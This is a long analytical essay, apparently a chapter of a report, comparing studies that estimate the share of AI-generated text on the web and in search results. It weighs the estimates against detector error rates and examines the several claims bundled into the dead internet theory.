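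The reliability of the 24% estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. In Visokay and colleagues' model, this overlap is small because Binoculars misses most generated text on the web. If Binoculars instead caught 34% of generated web pages, as it did with the co-written texts, and wrongly flagged 3% of human ones, at most a third of Open Pangram's flags would be correct.

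The timing supports their reading. If most of Open Pangram's flags were false alarms, there would be no obvious reason for their number to rise after ChatGPT appeared, unless people had begun to write like chatbots. Some may have, but probably not enough to explain so large a rise.

The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty because it assumes that each detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. The estimate barely moved under most of the alternatives the team tried, but in a pilot that let specificity keep drifting from one crawl to the next, the final figure fell to between 9% and 22%. A rise in flagged pages can mean more generated pages or more false alarms, and the data alone are not enough to tell which.

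### Why Pew found a third as much

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published by Pew Research Center. They used Open Pangram to score 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs that a model had written or edited them. The most comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is 32.8%, for English-language pages one month later.

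| | Pew Research Center | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latest snapshot | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Sample | Random English pages, 10,000 per snapshot | Pages in all languages, about 72,000 per snapshot, reweighted |
| Minimum length | None given | 500 characters of main text |
| Text scored | All body text on the page | Main text only |
| Threshold | Score of 0.2 | Set to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark |
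| English pages flagged before ChatGPT | About 1% | 4.5% |
| Correction for detector errors | None | False positives and false negatives |
| English result | 10% | 32.8% |

The largest identifiable cause is that Visokay and colleagues require pages to have at least 500 characters of main text. Only 58% of captured pages across the whole archive do. The rest include login screens, image galleries and pages with little but menus, and a detector will seldom flag those. If it flagged none of them, the 32.8% of eligible English pages that it flagged would make up about 19% of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. They describe that range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it.

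Language may account for a little more of the difference from Pew's figure. Common Crawl tags a quarter of eligible pages as containing both English and another language, sometimes only because of a foreign-language menu or footer. The share of generated or edited text on these pages was 20.2%. If Pew's English sample included them, the comparable figure is about 28% instead of 32.8%, or 16% after allowing for short pages.

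Correcting Pew's figure for detector errors would still leave it far below 32.8%. With 1% false positives and a sensitivity of 72%, the formula raises it from 10% to 12.7%. The corrected figure would reach 32.8% only if Open Pangram missed more than 70% of the generated pages in Pew's sample, far more than it missed in any English benchmark. Weighting should not explain much of the difference either, because both teams aimed to represent English pages in proportion to their numbers. At the recent rate of growth, the extra month would account for less than one percentage point.

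That leaves the text each team gave the detector and the threshold each chose. Pew scored everything in the body of a page, so a generated article could be scored together with menus, cookie notices and related links, which may lower the score. Pew's threshold of 0.2 was not especially strict. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* treats scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited text, and 0.2 is near the bottom of that range.

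Visokay and colleagues' procedure flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before ChatGPT, when there was almost no generated text to find, and Pew's flagged about 1%. Some of that difference comes from the large number of heavily linked sites in the first sample, where false alarms were most common. Reweighting the tiers by their share of pages lowers the 4.5% to about 3%, and allowing for short pages lowers it to just under 2%. This is still nearly twice Pew's rate, about the same ratio as between the 19% and 10% on new pages, which suggests that the teams prepared the text or set the threshold differently. Part of the difference will remain unexplained until someone runs both procedures on the same pages to see how much each of these choices contributes.

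Pew also checked its estimate by running 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the free version on 96% of them. Two detectors that label most pages human-written will often agree by chance, so the 96% overstates how well they match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters match perfectly, was 0.61. The two versions flagged similar shares of pages overall, but Pew had chosen its threshold of 0.2 to make the free version match the commercial one, so the check is not fully independent.

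Visokay and colleagues' figure is more relevant for pages with text to read, since authorship matters little for a login screen. It is also the less certain of the two, because it depends heavily on one detector. The two studies agree more closely on where generated text appears. In Pew's samples from 2026, 9.4% of .com pages showed signs of AI, about twice the share of .org pages and roughly ten times that of .edu and .gov pages. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) suggests that many schools and government bodies are choosing not to use AI on their official pages. Some surely are, but a university that keeps thousands of pages from 2015 online would have a low share of AI text whatever its current policy.

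### New articles

Among pages in Pew Research Center's July 2026 snapshot that were dated after ChatGPT's launch, 35% showed signs of AI. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web. But it notes that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% among newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) reports a higher share. Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies get found in search engines and chatbots, took 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl, each with at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. Every page had markup labelling it as an article for search engines, and Graphite's own classifier also identified it as an article or a list. The firm ran three commercial detectors, counted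 an article as generated if the detector classified it as mainly AI, and averaged the results.

A year after ChatGPT's launch, models were writing 36% of new articles, and after two years 48%. The share then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite, citing a separate study of its own, suspects this happened because publishers found that generated articles did badly in search. Pew's 35% may be consistent with these figures, because it covers dated pages of every kind and averages over more than three and a half years of publication, including the early months when few people used the tools.

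In Graphite's tests, its detectors flagged fewer than 2% of 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of the articles that Graphite had three recent models write. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated share of generated articles only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But the models wrote all the generated test articles from one simple set of instructions, and nobody edited them. Articles that publishers edit after a model drafts them may be harder to detect, and Graphite did not test any. If the detectors caught only 72% of generated articles in practice, the true share would be nearly 69%.

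The sample is also narrower than "the web". The markup comes from publishing software or from people who care about search rankings, so the sample could miss a hand-built site such as Ruth's. It probably includes many marketing blogs, which have the strongest reason to publish large numbers of cheap articles. Graphite's figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to how much generated text hobbyists and essayists publish.

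The human share of new articles can fall to half without people writing any less, so measuring a decline in human writing requires a count of human articles. Suppose people wrote all 1,000 articles published about old radios in 2021, and in 2026 they publish another 1,000 while models add 1,000 more. The human share has fallen from 100% to 50%, but people have published the same number of articles.

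### Stock and flow

Search Engine Journal reported Pew's 10% alongside Graphite's 49.9% under the heading "Other Estimates Disagree". The two figures are mostly compatible, because Pew's describes the pages that exist online and Graphite's describes only new articles. There are so many older pages that the generated share of the total would rise slowly even if every new article were generated.

Let *s* be the generated share of the stock, *f* the generated share of new pages, and *r* the yearly turnover, meaning the proportion of the pages online at the end of a year that appeared during it. If the pages that disappear are typical of the rest, the older pages make up 1 − *r* of the new stock and still have a generated share of *s*, so a year later the share is

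*s*′ = (1 − *r*)*s* + *rf* = *s* + *r*(*f* − *s*).

If the stock of pages starts with none generated, a fifth of it is replaced each year (*r* = 0.2), and models write half of the new pages (*f* = 0.5), the generated share is 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24.4% after three. The yearly gains shrink from 10 points to 8 to 6.4 because each year's new pages differ less from the stock they join. The share approaches 50% without passing it, and is 45% after ten years.

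The share of web pages with generated or edited text has grown faster since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then to August 2026. For English-only pages, the rate went from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year. If Graphite's plateau held for the whole web and turnover were steady, growth in the stock should have been slowing since early 2025.

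The earlier period is an awkward baseline because *f* was still climbing, but a rough calculation for English pages can account for this. Interpolating Graphite's figures gives an average *f* of about 35% in the earlier period, when *s* averaged 9%. In the later period, *f* was 50% and *s* averaged 24%. The difference between *f* and *s*, which drives growth, was therefore about 26 points in both periods. With constant turnover, the stock should have grown equally fast in both, but it grew about 60% faster in the later one.

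Pew's numbers show the same acceleration without a statistical model. Its share for .com pages rose by 1.2 points between the first and second halves of 2025 and by 2.7 points in the following half-year, while Graphite's share of new articles stayed flat. Pew also used Open Pangram, so its numbers are a check on Visokay and colleagues' modelling but not on the detector. When Visokay and colleagues let specificity drift in a pilot, the late rise became a decline, so a growing number of false alarms could in principle explain some of the acceleration.

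Faster turnover could also explain it, but this seems unlikely. Generated pages are easy to make, so people may be adding more pages of every kind each year. To fit the English figures, *r* would have to rise from about 0.26 to 0.42, and at such rates most of the web would be younger than ChatGPT. Pew's figures suggest a smaller share. If 35% of newer pages and 1% of older ones carry a flag, and 10% do overall, then only about a quarter of pages are newer. That estimate assumes that dated pages are typical, which they may not be, but it would have to be badly wrong to allow a turnover of two fifths a year.

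More likely, *f* has levelled off for articles but is still rising for other pages. Graphite left out product descriptions, lists of services and company home pages, which are what small businesses in the least-linked tiers publish, and those tiers supplied most of the growth. Owners also rewrite pages that are already online. If the French roofer asks a chatbot to polish a page he wrote in 2016, the generated or edited share of the stock rises, but a count of new articles does not include that page.

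## The dead internet hypothesis and its several claims

The dead internet hypothesis, better known as the dead internet theory, is the idea that bots and generated content have replaced most human activity online. It began as a conspiracy theory. Since ChatGPT appeared, many people who reject the conspiracy theory have used the name for the growth of bots and generated text. The hypothesis combines at least five claims, and traffic counts are direct evidence for only one. Osmonbekov cited such counts in July 2026 to support the statement that the idea had "become a measurable fact".

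### From advertising fraud to a conspiracy theory

Max Read's New York Magazine essay *How Much of the Internet Is Fake?* (2018) begins with the US indictment of eight people accused of cheating advertisers out of $36 million. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *When the Internet Is Mostly Fake*, Read explained how such a fraud works. Advertisers want to appear in respected publications, so the fraudsters build a site that looks like *The Economist* or *Vogue*. The advertisers then pay for visits made by programs that move a fake cursor to look human.

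Engineers at YouTube had feared that fake views would become so common that their software would treat them as normal and flag the real ones. They called this the Inversion, and Read borrowed the term. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, he wrote that the internet passed the Inversion in 2018, though "not in some strict numerical sense". He meant a change in perception. He told an interviewer on Spokane Public Radio (2018) that real things begin to seem fake and fake things begin to seem real. His argument did not require people to have left the internet, although he did cite bot counts. Gillespie (2018), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot*, repeated his figure that people generally account for less than 60% of web traffic.

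That idea came from a forum called Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. A user named IlluminatiPirate started the thread, "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake", in January 2021, according to Futurism's *Bots on Bots*. The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* reports that IlluminatiPirate cited Read's essay and dated the internet's death to about 2016 or the start of 2017, calling what was left "empty and devoid of people". The Swaddle's *What the ‘Dead Internet Theory’ Predicted About the Future of Digital Life* quotes the post's claim that the US government was engaged in "an artificial intelligence powered gaslighting of the entire world population", partly to make people buy more.

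The Atlantic gave the idea a much larger audience later that year. Tiffany (2021), in *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True*, began with three Twitter accounts that had posted nearly identical sentences starting "i hate texting". The posts received 16,000, nearly 33,000 and more than 48,000 likes. Tiffany rejected the conspiracy but wrote that its believers "kind of have a point". Her example shows why the point is hard to settle, since either bots or teenagers copying a line that had worked for somebody else could have produced the posts, and the posts alone don't reveal who liked them.

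ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the idea respectable. In autumn 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that he had never taken the theory seriously but that there now seemed to be many Twitter accounts run by language models, and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, said that much of the internet was "now just dead" (Fortune, 2025). By then the original thread had more than 363,000 views.

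People who invoke the theory no longer agree on what it is. According to a 2024 article in The Conversation, the theory is not that most of a person's online interactions are fake. *The Dead Internet Theory* (Muzumdar, Cheemalapati and colleagues, 2025) keeps the accusation that corporations and governments manipulate online spaces. The hypothesis is easier to judge when split into five claims.

1. Most activity online is automated.
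2. Most content online is generated.
3. Most of what a person meets online does not come from people.
4. Bots mainly interact with other bots.
5. States or companies arranged all this in order to control people.

The claim about what people encounter online matters most for independent writers. It is close to a claim about *g*, the share of people's page views that go to generated pages. A high *g* would mean that human writers were losing readers to those pages.

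### Automated activity and generated content

Request counts can test the claim about activity, but the result depends on which requests are counted. Bots make most requests for HTML on Cloudflare's network but only about a third of all requests. They also made most visits in some of Imperva's samples from more than a decade ago, so a bot majority can't be used to date the internet's supposed death.

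Testing the claim about content requires a detector and a representative sample of pages. The estimates of 10% from Pew and 24% from Visokay and colleagues are well short of a majority of pages online, although models write about half of the new English articles in Graphite's sample. The claim was wrong when IlluminatiPirate made it in January 2021, because almost nobody was publishing generated text then.

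Much of the case for the other three claims rests on these first two. Muzumdar and colleagues cite estimates that bots make up 40% to 60% of web traffic as support for the idea that machines now drive social media. But even a 60% share could consist entirely of visits like Googlebot's to Ruth's post on radio hum, where the bot fetches a page that Ruth wrote, publishes nothing, and is never encountered by a reader.

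### How new websites have changed

The most direct test of how generated text affects the web is *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026). They drew pages from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that has saved web pages for decades, in 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, at most one per site, and took the earliest saved copy of each. They kept the longest paragraph from each page if it was in English and had at least 100 words.

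The researchers compared four detectors and chose Pangram v3, a commercial product that classifies text as generated, AI-assisted or human. It made no errors in their tests on passages of more than 50 words. Pangram later gave the team a grant to cover its use but had no role in designing the study. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were generated or AI-assisted, compared with none before ChatGPT.

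Because each site counts once, this is closer to a share of sites than a share of pages. A company that publishes 50,000 generated pages has the same weight as Ruth's site. The team also dated pages by when the Archive first saved them. A page Ruth wrote in 2015 would count as new in 2024 if the Archive first saved it then. The true share for newly written pages could therefore be somewhat higher.

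The team then tested six common beliefs about the effects of generated text. For each belief, they chose a measure and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text across the monthly samples. They also asked 853 US adults what they believed, and about 300 people answered each question. In the table, *p* is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no relationship.

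| Belief | Adults who agree | What the team measured | Correlation with AI text | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 (*p* = 0.004) | Yes |
| False information is more common | 75.1% | Share of factual claims that checkers refuted | −0.19 (*p* = 0.27) | No |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (*p* = 0.0003) | Yes |
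| Articles link less to outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (*p* = 0.48) | No |
| Texts are longer but contain less | 60.7% | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 (*p* = 0.89) | No |
| Individual styles are disappearing | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 (*p* = 0.17) | No |

Most people who were asked about each of the six beliefs agreed with it, but the data supported only two. The data did not support the most popular belief, that individual styles are disappearing. (The published percentages for false information add up to 110%, so at least one is a misprint. If the error is in the 75.1% given for agreement, the correct figure is probably 65.1%, which is still a majority.) People who rarely use AI were more likely to believe in the harms. Among respondents who took a side, 88.3% of infrequent users agreed with the statements, compared with 76.2%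 of regular users.

The two supported effects are real differences between the groups of pages, but their cause is less clear. Pages with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, but similarity was very low in both groups (0.070 and 0.053, on a scale where 1 means identical). Their average score for positive tone was about twice as high, at 0.70 compared with 0.34. Some of this could come from the kinds of pages that people generate. A roofer's list of services, for example, has a positive tone whoever writes it. The monthly correlations can't rule this out, because AI text grew through most of the period and anything else that changed steadily over those years would also correlate with it.

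Dolezal and colleagues found no decline in accuracy, but their sample was too small to show that accuracy held up. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles, or about eight a month. With no more than five claims per article, each month's error rate is based on at most 38 claims. If a tenth of all claims were false, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by about five percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

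The survey and the measurements also differ slightly in subject, since respondents judged whether they were *encountering* false information more often, while the team measured what new websites contained. Someone who saw more false information in a social media feed could truthfully agree with the statement even if new websites were no less accurate than before.

### What people meet on social platforms

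Researchers testing the claim that most of what a person sees online is not from people would have to record what a sample of people saw and establish who wrote it. This is hardest on social platforms, where anyone can easily open an account under any name, many posts are too short for a detector, and the companies hold the records of who saw what. Most outside researchers therefore count accounts or posts instead.

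La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched for generated text in 51 large Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. They set a strict threshold and examined only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which left 9 million of the 38 million collected. Generated comments were marginal overall. Their monthly share peaked at 8.5% in a forum for teenagers and 1.3% in the one for politics. They attracted about as many votes as human comments, so there is no sign that readers ignored them.

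The study's strict threshold misses some generated text, and the study leaves out three quarters of the comments because they are short. It may also count some human writing as generated. La Cava and colleagues found a consistently high share of generated text in the teenagers' forum and concluded that its members were early adopters. But their data begin in January 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT was released, and teenagers who repeat the same jokes also write predictable text, which a detector could mistake for generated text.

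*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in Reddit's question-and-answer forums relative to other forums, although question-and-answer forums would be an obvious place for people to paste in chatbot replies. This is a relative change and does not give the total amount of machine-written comments, but it does not fit the idea of a takeover by machines.

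For X, formerly Twitter, the best-known figures are old. The company's own disclosures put false or spam accounts below 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to, according to *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026). The often-repeated estimate that bots are 9% to 15% of users dates from 2017, as *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) notes. In a labelled dataset used in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?*, bot accounts posted about 1.3 times as often as human ones. At that rate, bots would write 6% to 7% of posts if they held 5% of accounts, and about 19% if they held 15%. Neither share is close to a majority, but both estimates predate the accounts Altman complained about, so his impression may be right, although he offered no count.

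On present evidence, the claim is unproven for social platforms and probably false for Reddit up to 2024. Elsewhere on the web, the top of the range for a random surfer is 21% of page visits, well short of a majority, though that figure doesn't cover what people find through search.

### Whether bots killed Digg

Digg, a site where people post links and vote on them, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed in March, blaming bots for its failure. PC Gamer (2026) concluded that the dead internet theory "is now real", and 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* also attributed the closure to bots.

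Justin Mezzell, the chief executive, was less categorical in Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). He wrote that spammers noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and tried its own tools and outside vendors, but still could not trust the votes. He also wrote that Digg had underestimated how attached people were to the communities they already used, and that presenting it as an alternative to established platforms was "a race we were never going to win". On the day of the closure, Digg's management posted that the company had not found the right product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people wanted.

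Bots clearly damaged Digg, but it might have struggled even without them. Mezzell did not give the number of genuine users or the share of votes that were fake, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of bots from a lack of interest. A chief executive also has some reason to put the bots first, since they are the less embarrassing explanation. The case shows that a new platform can attract automated spam faster than it can remove it, but not that people have left the internet. Mezzell's second explanation is that they were happily settled somewhere else.

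### Bots talking to bots

The claim that bots mainly interact with other bots is much stronger than the claim that there are many of them. Suppose bots write a fifth of the comments on a platform and everybody replies at random. Then 4% of replies (0.2 × 0.2) are from one bot to another, 32% involve a bot and a person, and 64% are between people. For bot-to-bot replies to pass half, bots would have to write about 71% of all comments, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. Bots don't choose at random, and a bot network that promotes its own posts would have a higher share of bot-to-bot replies. To establish that bots mainly interact with each other, researchers would need to know whether a bot or a person wrote each comment and each reply to it.

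Reddit has had forums for this kind of exchange. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. It found four communities of bots that were running GPT-2, an early language model, in 2021. In some of these, the bots imitated ordinary Reddit users talking to one another. By 2024 the communities had largely dissolved, and the only one that had grown was a forum where people also took part.

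The number of active bots in the study also fell from the start of 2022. Bots that pose as humans seldom collected the ten user votes needed for inclusion, so Sun and colleagues cannot say whether those declined. AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation program, has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015 and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the study combined. It helps people run their forums and does not pretend to be human.

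The clearest example of bots interacting with bots is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that has more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) could not verify that every post came from an agent rather than a person or a simpler bot. The agents also don't converse much. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that they hardly ever argue and that reciprocity is negligible. Moltbook proves that such places can exist, but people built it for this purpose and set its agents running, as the agents' habit of writing about "my human" reflects. It therefore doesn't show how bots behave on sites where people gather.

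### Whether somebody arranged it

Evidence for a plan to control people would be orders, budgets or testimony from those who carried it out. A rise in the number of bots is not evidence of one, because many people with separate motives could cause it. The known motives are mostly commercial. The fraudsters in Read's essay wanted advertisers' money, and the spammers on Digg wanted to rank higher in Google. Dolezal and colleagues also attribute the spread of generated text largely to economic incentives rather than coordinated intent, but they cite other research for this and did not test it.

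States use bots for political interference, and companies add them to their own platforms. Connor Hayes, a vice-president at Meta, has said that the company expects AI accounts with their own profiles and posts on its services. These are separate projects with different aims, whereas the original theory requires a single effort that had already emptied the internet by 2016 or 2017, several years before any language model could have written enough convincing posts.

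The claim also fits badly with the rest of the theory. A government that wants to manipulate people online needs people there to read what it posts, so the emptier the internet is, the less anyone can control people through it. In The New Atlantis in 2023, Robert Mariani attributed the theory's appeal to a gut feeling that "an impersonal manipulative force" could be behind accounts that each appear to belong to one person. A count of bots will not dispel that feeling, because anyone who has it can still suspect the accounts classed as human.

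### The Zombie Internet

In a May 2026 passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the journalist Jason Koebler instead calls the result the Zombie Internet, because large parts of it are "not just bots talking to bots or bots talking to people". He describes people who use AI talking to people who don't and to others who do, people creating agents and telling them to interact with strangers, and someone giving heartfelt advice to an account that a marketing firm runs.

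All five claims encourage the mistake of dividing everything online into human and machine, which Koebler's description avoids. Whether a person or a program posted something is a separate question from whether a person or a model wrote it.

| | A person wrote the words | A model wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| A person posted them | Ruth's post on radio hum | A roofer's page that he asked a chatbot to write |
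| A program posted them | A bot that shares the headlines of Ruth's posts | An agent's comment on Moltbook |

A bot count separates the two rows, and a text detector tries to separate the two columns. Adding their results would count the Moltbook comment twice. Neither method identifies the marketing firm's account, which deceives readers about who is speaking and why, and its posts could belong in any of the four boxes.

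Koebler's Zombie Internet fits the evidence better than the dead internet hypothesis does. It allows for AI-assisted pages and for the small group of users who, in La Cava and colleagues' data, often post much of a forum's generated text. It is also much harder to refute, because Koebler gives no proportions and almost any mixture of people and machines would match his description.

Koebler does describe a harm that counts of bots and pages leave out. He finds AI writing exhausting to filter out and thinks it is starting to distort how people write. Dolezal and colleagues raise the related possibility that readers who can't tell AI writing from human writing will come to distrust everything online. This is close to what Read meant by the Inversion. Ruth's server would still record a human visit if Anders opened her post, decided that a chatbot had written the tidy list of capacitor values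 she had measured herself, and closed the page.

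## Crowding out: whether generated pages take human writers' place in search

A generated page takes a reader from a human writer only if it displaces the writer's page in search results where that reader would have found it. A generated page on a question that no person has written about takes no readers from human writers, because someone searching for an answer would otherwise have found nothing.

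Ruth's post can lose readers while staying in the search results. Suppose 1,000 people a month search for the cause of a radio's hum, and 250 open the first link, 130 the second and 5 the eleventh. If her post is first, it loses 120 readers a month when one generated page is placed above it, and 245 when ten are. Google's Danny Sullivan said in Search Engine Roundtable's *My Interview Of Google's Search Liaison On The August 2024 Core Update* (2024) that slipping from first to second can have "a notable traffic impact" on a page that Google still rates highly.

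Crowding out therefore depends on how often people encounter generated text, not on how much of it exists. This exposure is easiest to measure in search results, because researchers can run the queries themselves.

### Generated sites in Bing's results

In *DeGenTWeb* (2026), the computer scientists He and Govindan looked for websites whose informational prose is mostly generated, with little human input. They classified whole sites instead of single pages because their detector, Binoculars, often misjudges a page. If one author, human or machine, wrote most of a site, the detector should classify more of its pages correctly than incorrectly.

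For each site, the researchers took 15 pages of English prose, discarding short pages, lists, and pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the site. They then gave a simple classifier nine numbers describing the spread of the 15 Binoculars scores, which were every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th. The classifier had been trained on sites archived in 2014 and on copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text.

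In nine out of ten trials, the method wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the generated ones. With one page per site instead of 15, it missed up to 15.2% of the generated sites. It almost never flagged sites where a model had only polished human text. One wrongly flagged site hosts the Bible, which appears so often in training text that language models can easily predict its wording.

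Of the 117,069 sites classified from Common Crawl's archive for 2020 to 2026, 7.3% were mostly generated. The share rose from 2.0% of sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% of those first archived in the first half of 2025, and was 20.9% for early 2026. The paper's abstract gives the 20.9% figure, but it covers only 2,839 newly archived sites, not the whole web.

To measure exposure to generated sites, the team searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 wikiHow how-to articles between February and August 2025. They could classify 18,169 of the sites in the results, and 13.6% of those were mostly generated. At least one such site appeared in the top 20 results for 63.5% of the queries, and in the top 10 for 43.8%.

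In two thirds of searches, at least one of the 20 links led to a generated site, but these sites made up a much smaller share of all links. They appeared about six times each, or roughly 15,000 times in 200,000 results, which is 1.5 links in every 20. The real number is probably higher, because nearly half the results came from sites that the team could not classify. If generated sites were as common among those results as among the rest, the figure would be just under three in 20.

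Among sites that reached Bing's top 20, generated sites ranked almost as high as the rest, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11. This comparison excludes sites that Bing kept out of the top 20, so it can't measure how much Bing filters.

### Why the true figures are higher

Binoculars misses text from the newest models. It caught nearly all of the sites that the team made with Wix's AI website builder in April 2025, but after Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, it flagged none of 67 new ones. It also missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The apparent fall from 25.0% to 20.9% may therefore only mean that generated text has become harder to detect.

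The method also leaves out sites that are only partly generated. Among 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's launch, 14% had clearly shifted towards machine-like scores. When the researchers randomly shuffled the pages' dates, only 1% of sites showed such a shift.

The method can judge only sites with at least 15 suitable pages, so the figures are lower bounds only for those sites. Fewer than a tenth of the sites sampled from Common Crawl had that many. If Ruth has published a dozen posts, her site gets no label, and neither does a generated site of the same size.

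### Who runs the generated sites

Most owners of generated sites want customers or advertising money. In the Common Crawl sample, the owners of 79.6% of the generated sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% for the other sites. Many of the generated sites belonged to plumbers, heating contractors and clinics. Sites run by individuals or organisations made up about 2% of the generated group and 20% of the rest, so the generated sites competing with Ruth's are unlikely to be run by fellow hobbyists.

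Two thirds of the generated sites in Bing's results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of these had been unused or dormant until somebody revived them. HackySackGame.com, for example, came to host injury advice, and the former address of a nonprofit research centre carried posts on topics as varied as weather and tattoos. Most of the others seem to have switched from human to generated text. One site's car-maintenance guides all began with a stray code marker of the kind that chatbots put around their output. Judging by what the Archive captured, the typical generated site with a steady earlier record published new pages 2.3 times as fast after ChatGPT's launch as before it.

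These sites mostly earn from visitors who come once. Only 3.1% had a subscription or donation link, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and these sites were more likely to carry Google's AdSense advertisements. The largest group that He and Govindan traced to one AdSense account had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every post to one invented author with a generated portrait.

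Another 32 near-identical sites carried no advertisements but linked to sites that pay for such links to rank higher. A site like this can earn money without readers, because only a search engine's crawler has to see the link. It could still harm Ruth by lifting a paying customer above her in the results.

### What ranks on Google

Far more people use Google than Bing, and the best-known study of Google's results seems much more reassuring. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the marketing firm Graphite collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It ran the English articles and lists through a detector called Surfer, which classed 86% as written by people and 14% as generated.

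The two studies largely agree. Graphite's 14% is a share of articles and the 13.6% for Bing is a share of sites, but in both, roughly one item in seven in the search results is generated. If 14% of results were generated and scattered at random, 95% of searches would show at least one in the top 20. A reader could see generated pages in most searches even though people wrote most of the results.

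Graphite's figure of 14% may be too high. In the firm's own tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of generated ones. Correcting for those errors lowers the figure to about 10%. Surfer flagged 7% of the articles ranked first, and the same correction lowers that to 3%.

*Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) reports higher figures from a newer analysis by Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings. In June 2026 the company collected results from 100,000 Google searches and ran its AI detector on about 150,000 pages of at least 350 words. The detector estimated that at least half the text was AI-written on 16.5% of pages in first place and 21% of those in tenth.

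| Unit counted | Period | Mostly generated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English articles | January to March 2025 | 49.6% | Graphite |
| Sites first archived in the period | January to June 2025 | 25.0% | He and Govindan |
| Sites in Bing's top 20 for how-to searches | February to August 2025 | 13.6% | He and Govindan |
| Articles on Google's first two pages | June 2025 | 14% | Graphite |
| Articles ranked first on Google | June 2025 | 7% | Graphite |
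| Pages ranked first on Google | June 2026 | 16.5% | Law |

The two figures for first place may differ because generated pages rose quickly in a year, or because the figures come from different detectors. Ahrefs gives no error rates for its detector, and the median page in first place scored 17% AI text, so the detector may be finding traces of AI in a lot of human writing. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages* reports that a 2025 version of the study found almost no correlation between a page's AI score and its rank.

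### How much the ranking filters out

Graphite compares the 14% of articles in Google's results that are generated with the half of new articles that are, and concludes that generated articles perform badly in search. Much of that gap exists because search results can include older articles, such as one from 2012, while the 50% covers only new ones. At the growth rate that Visokay and colleagues estimate, about 20% of all English-only pages contained text that models had generated or edited in June 2025, which is a broader measure than Graphite's. Generated articles were therefore somewhat less common in Google's results than on the web as a whole, but the difference was much smaller than the one between 14% and 50%.

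Pages that compete directly provide better evidence of filtering. When Graphite compared one human and one generated article for the same search term, the human one tended to rank higher, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In Ahrefs' data, pages with less than half AI text received two to three times as many impressions (appearances of a link in someone's search results) as the others. The pages with more AI text made up 36% of the sample. If the impression figures are averages per page, those pages received only 16% to 22% of all impressions.

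Generated pages could rank lower even if Google is not detecting AI. Law thinks they usually do so because they repeat common knowledge and lack first-hand experience, and notes that the sites relying on them may be newer or less established. Generated pages are also concentrated on sites with few incoming links, which is a disadvantage in search regardless of who wrote the text.

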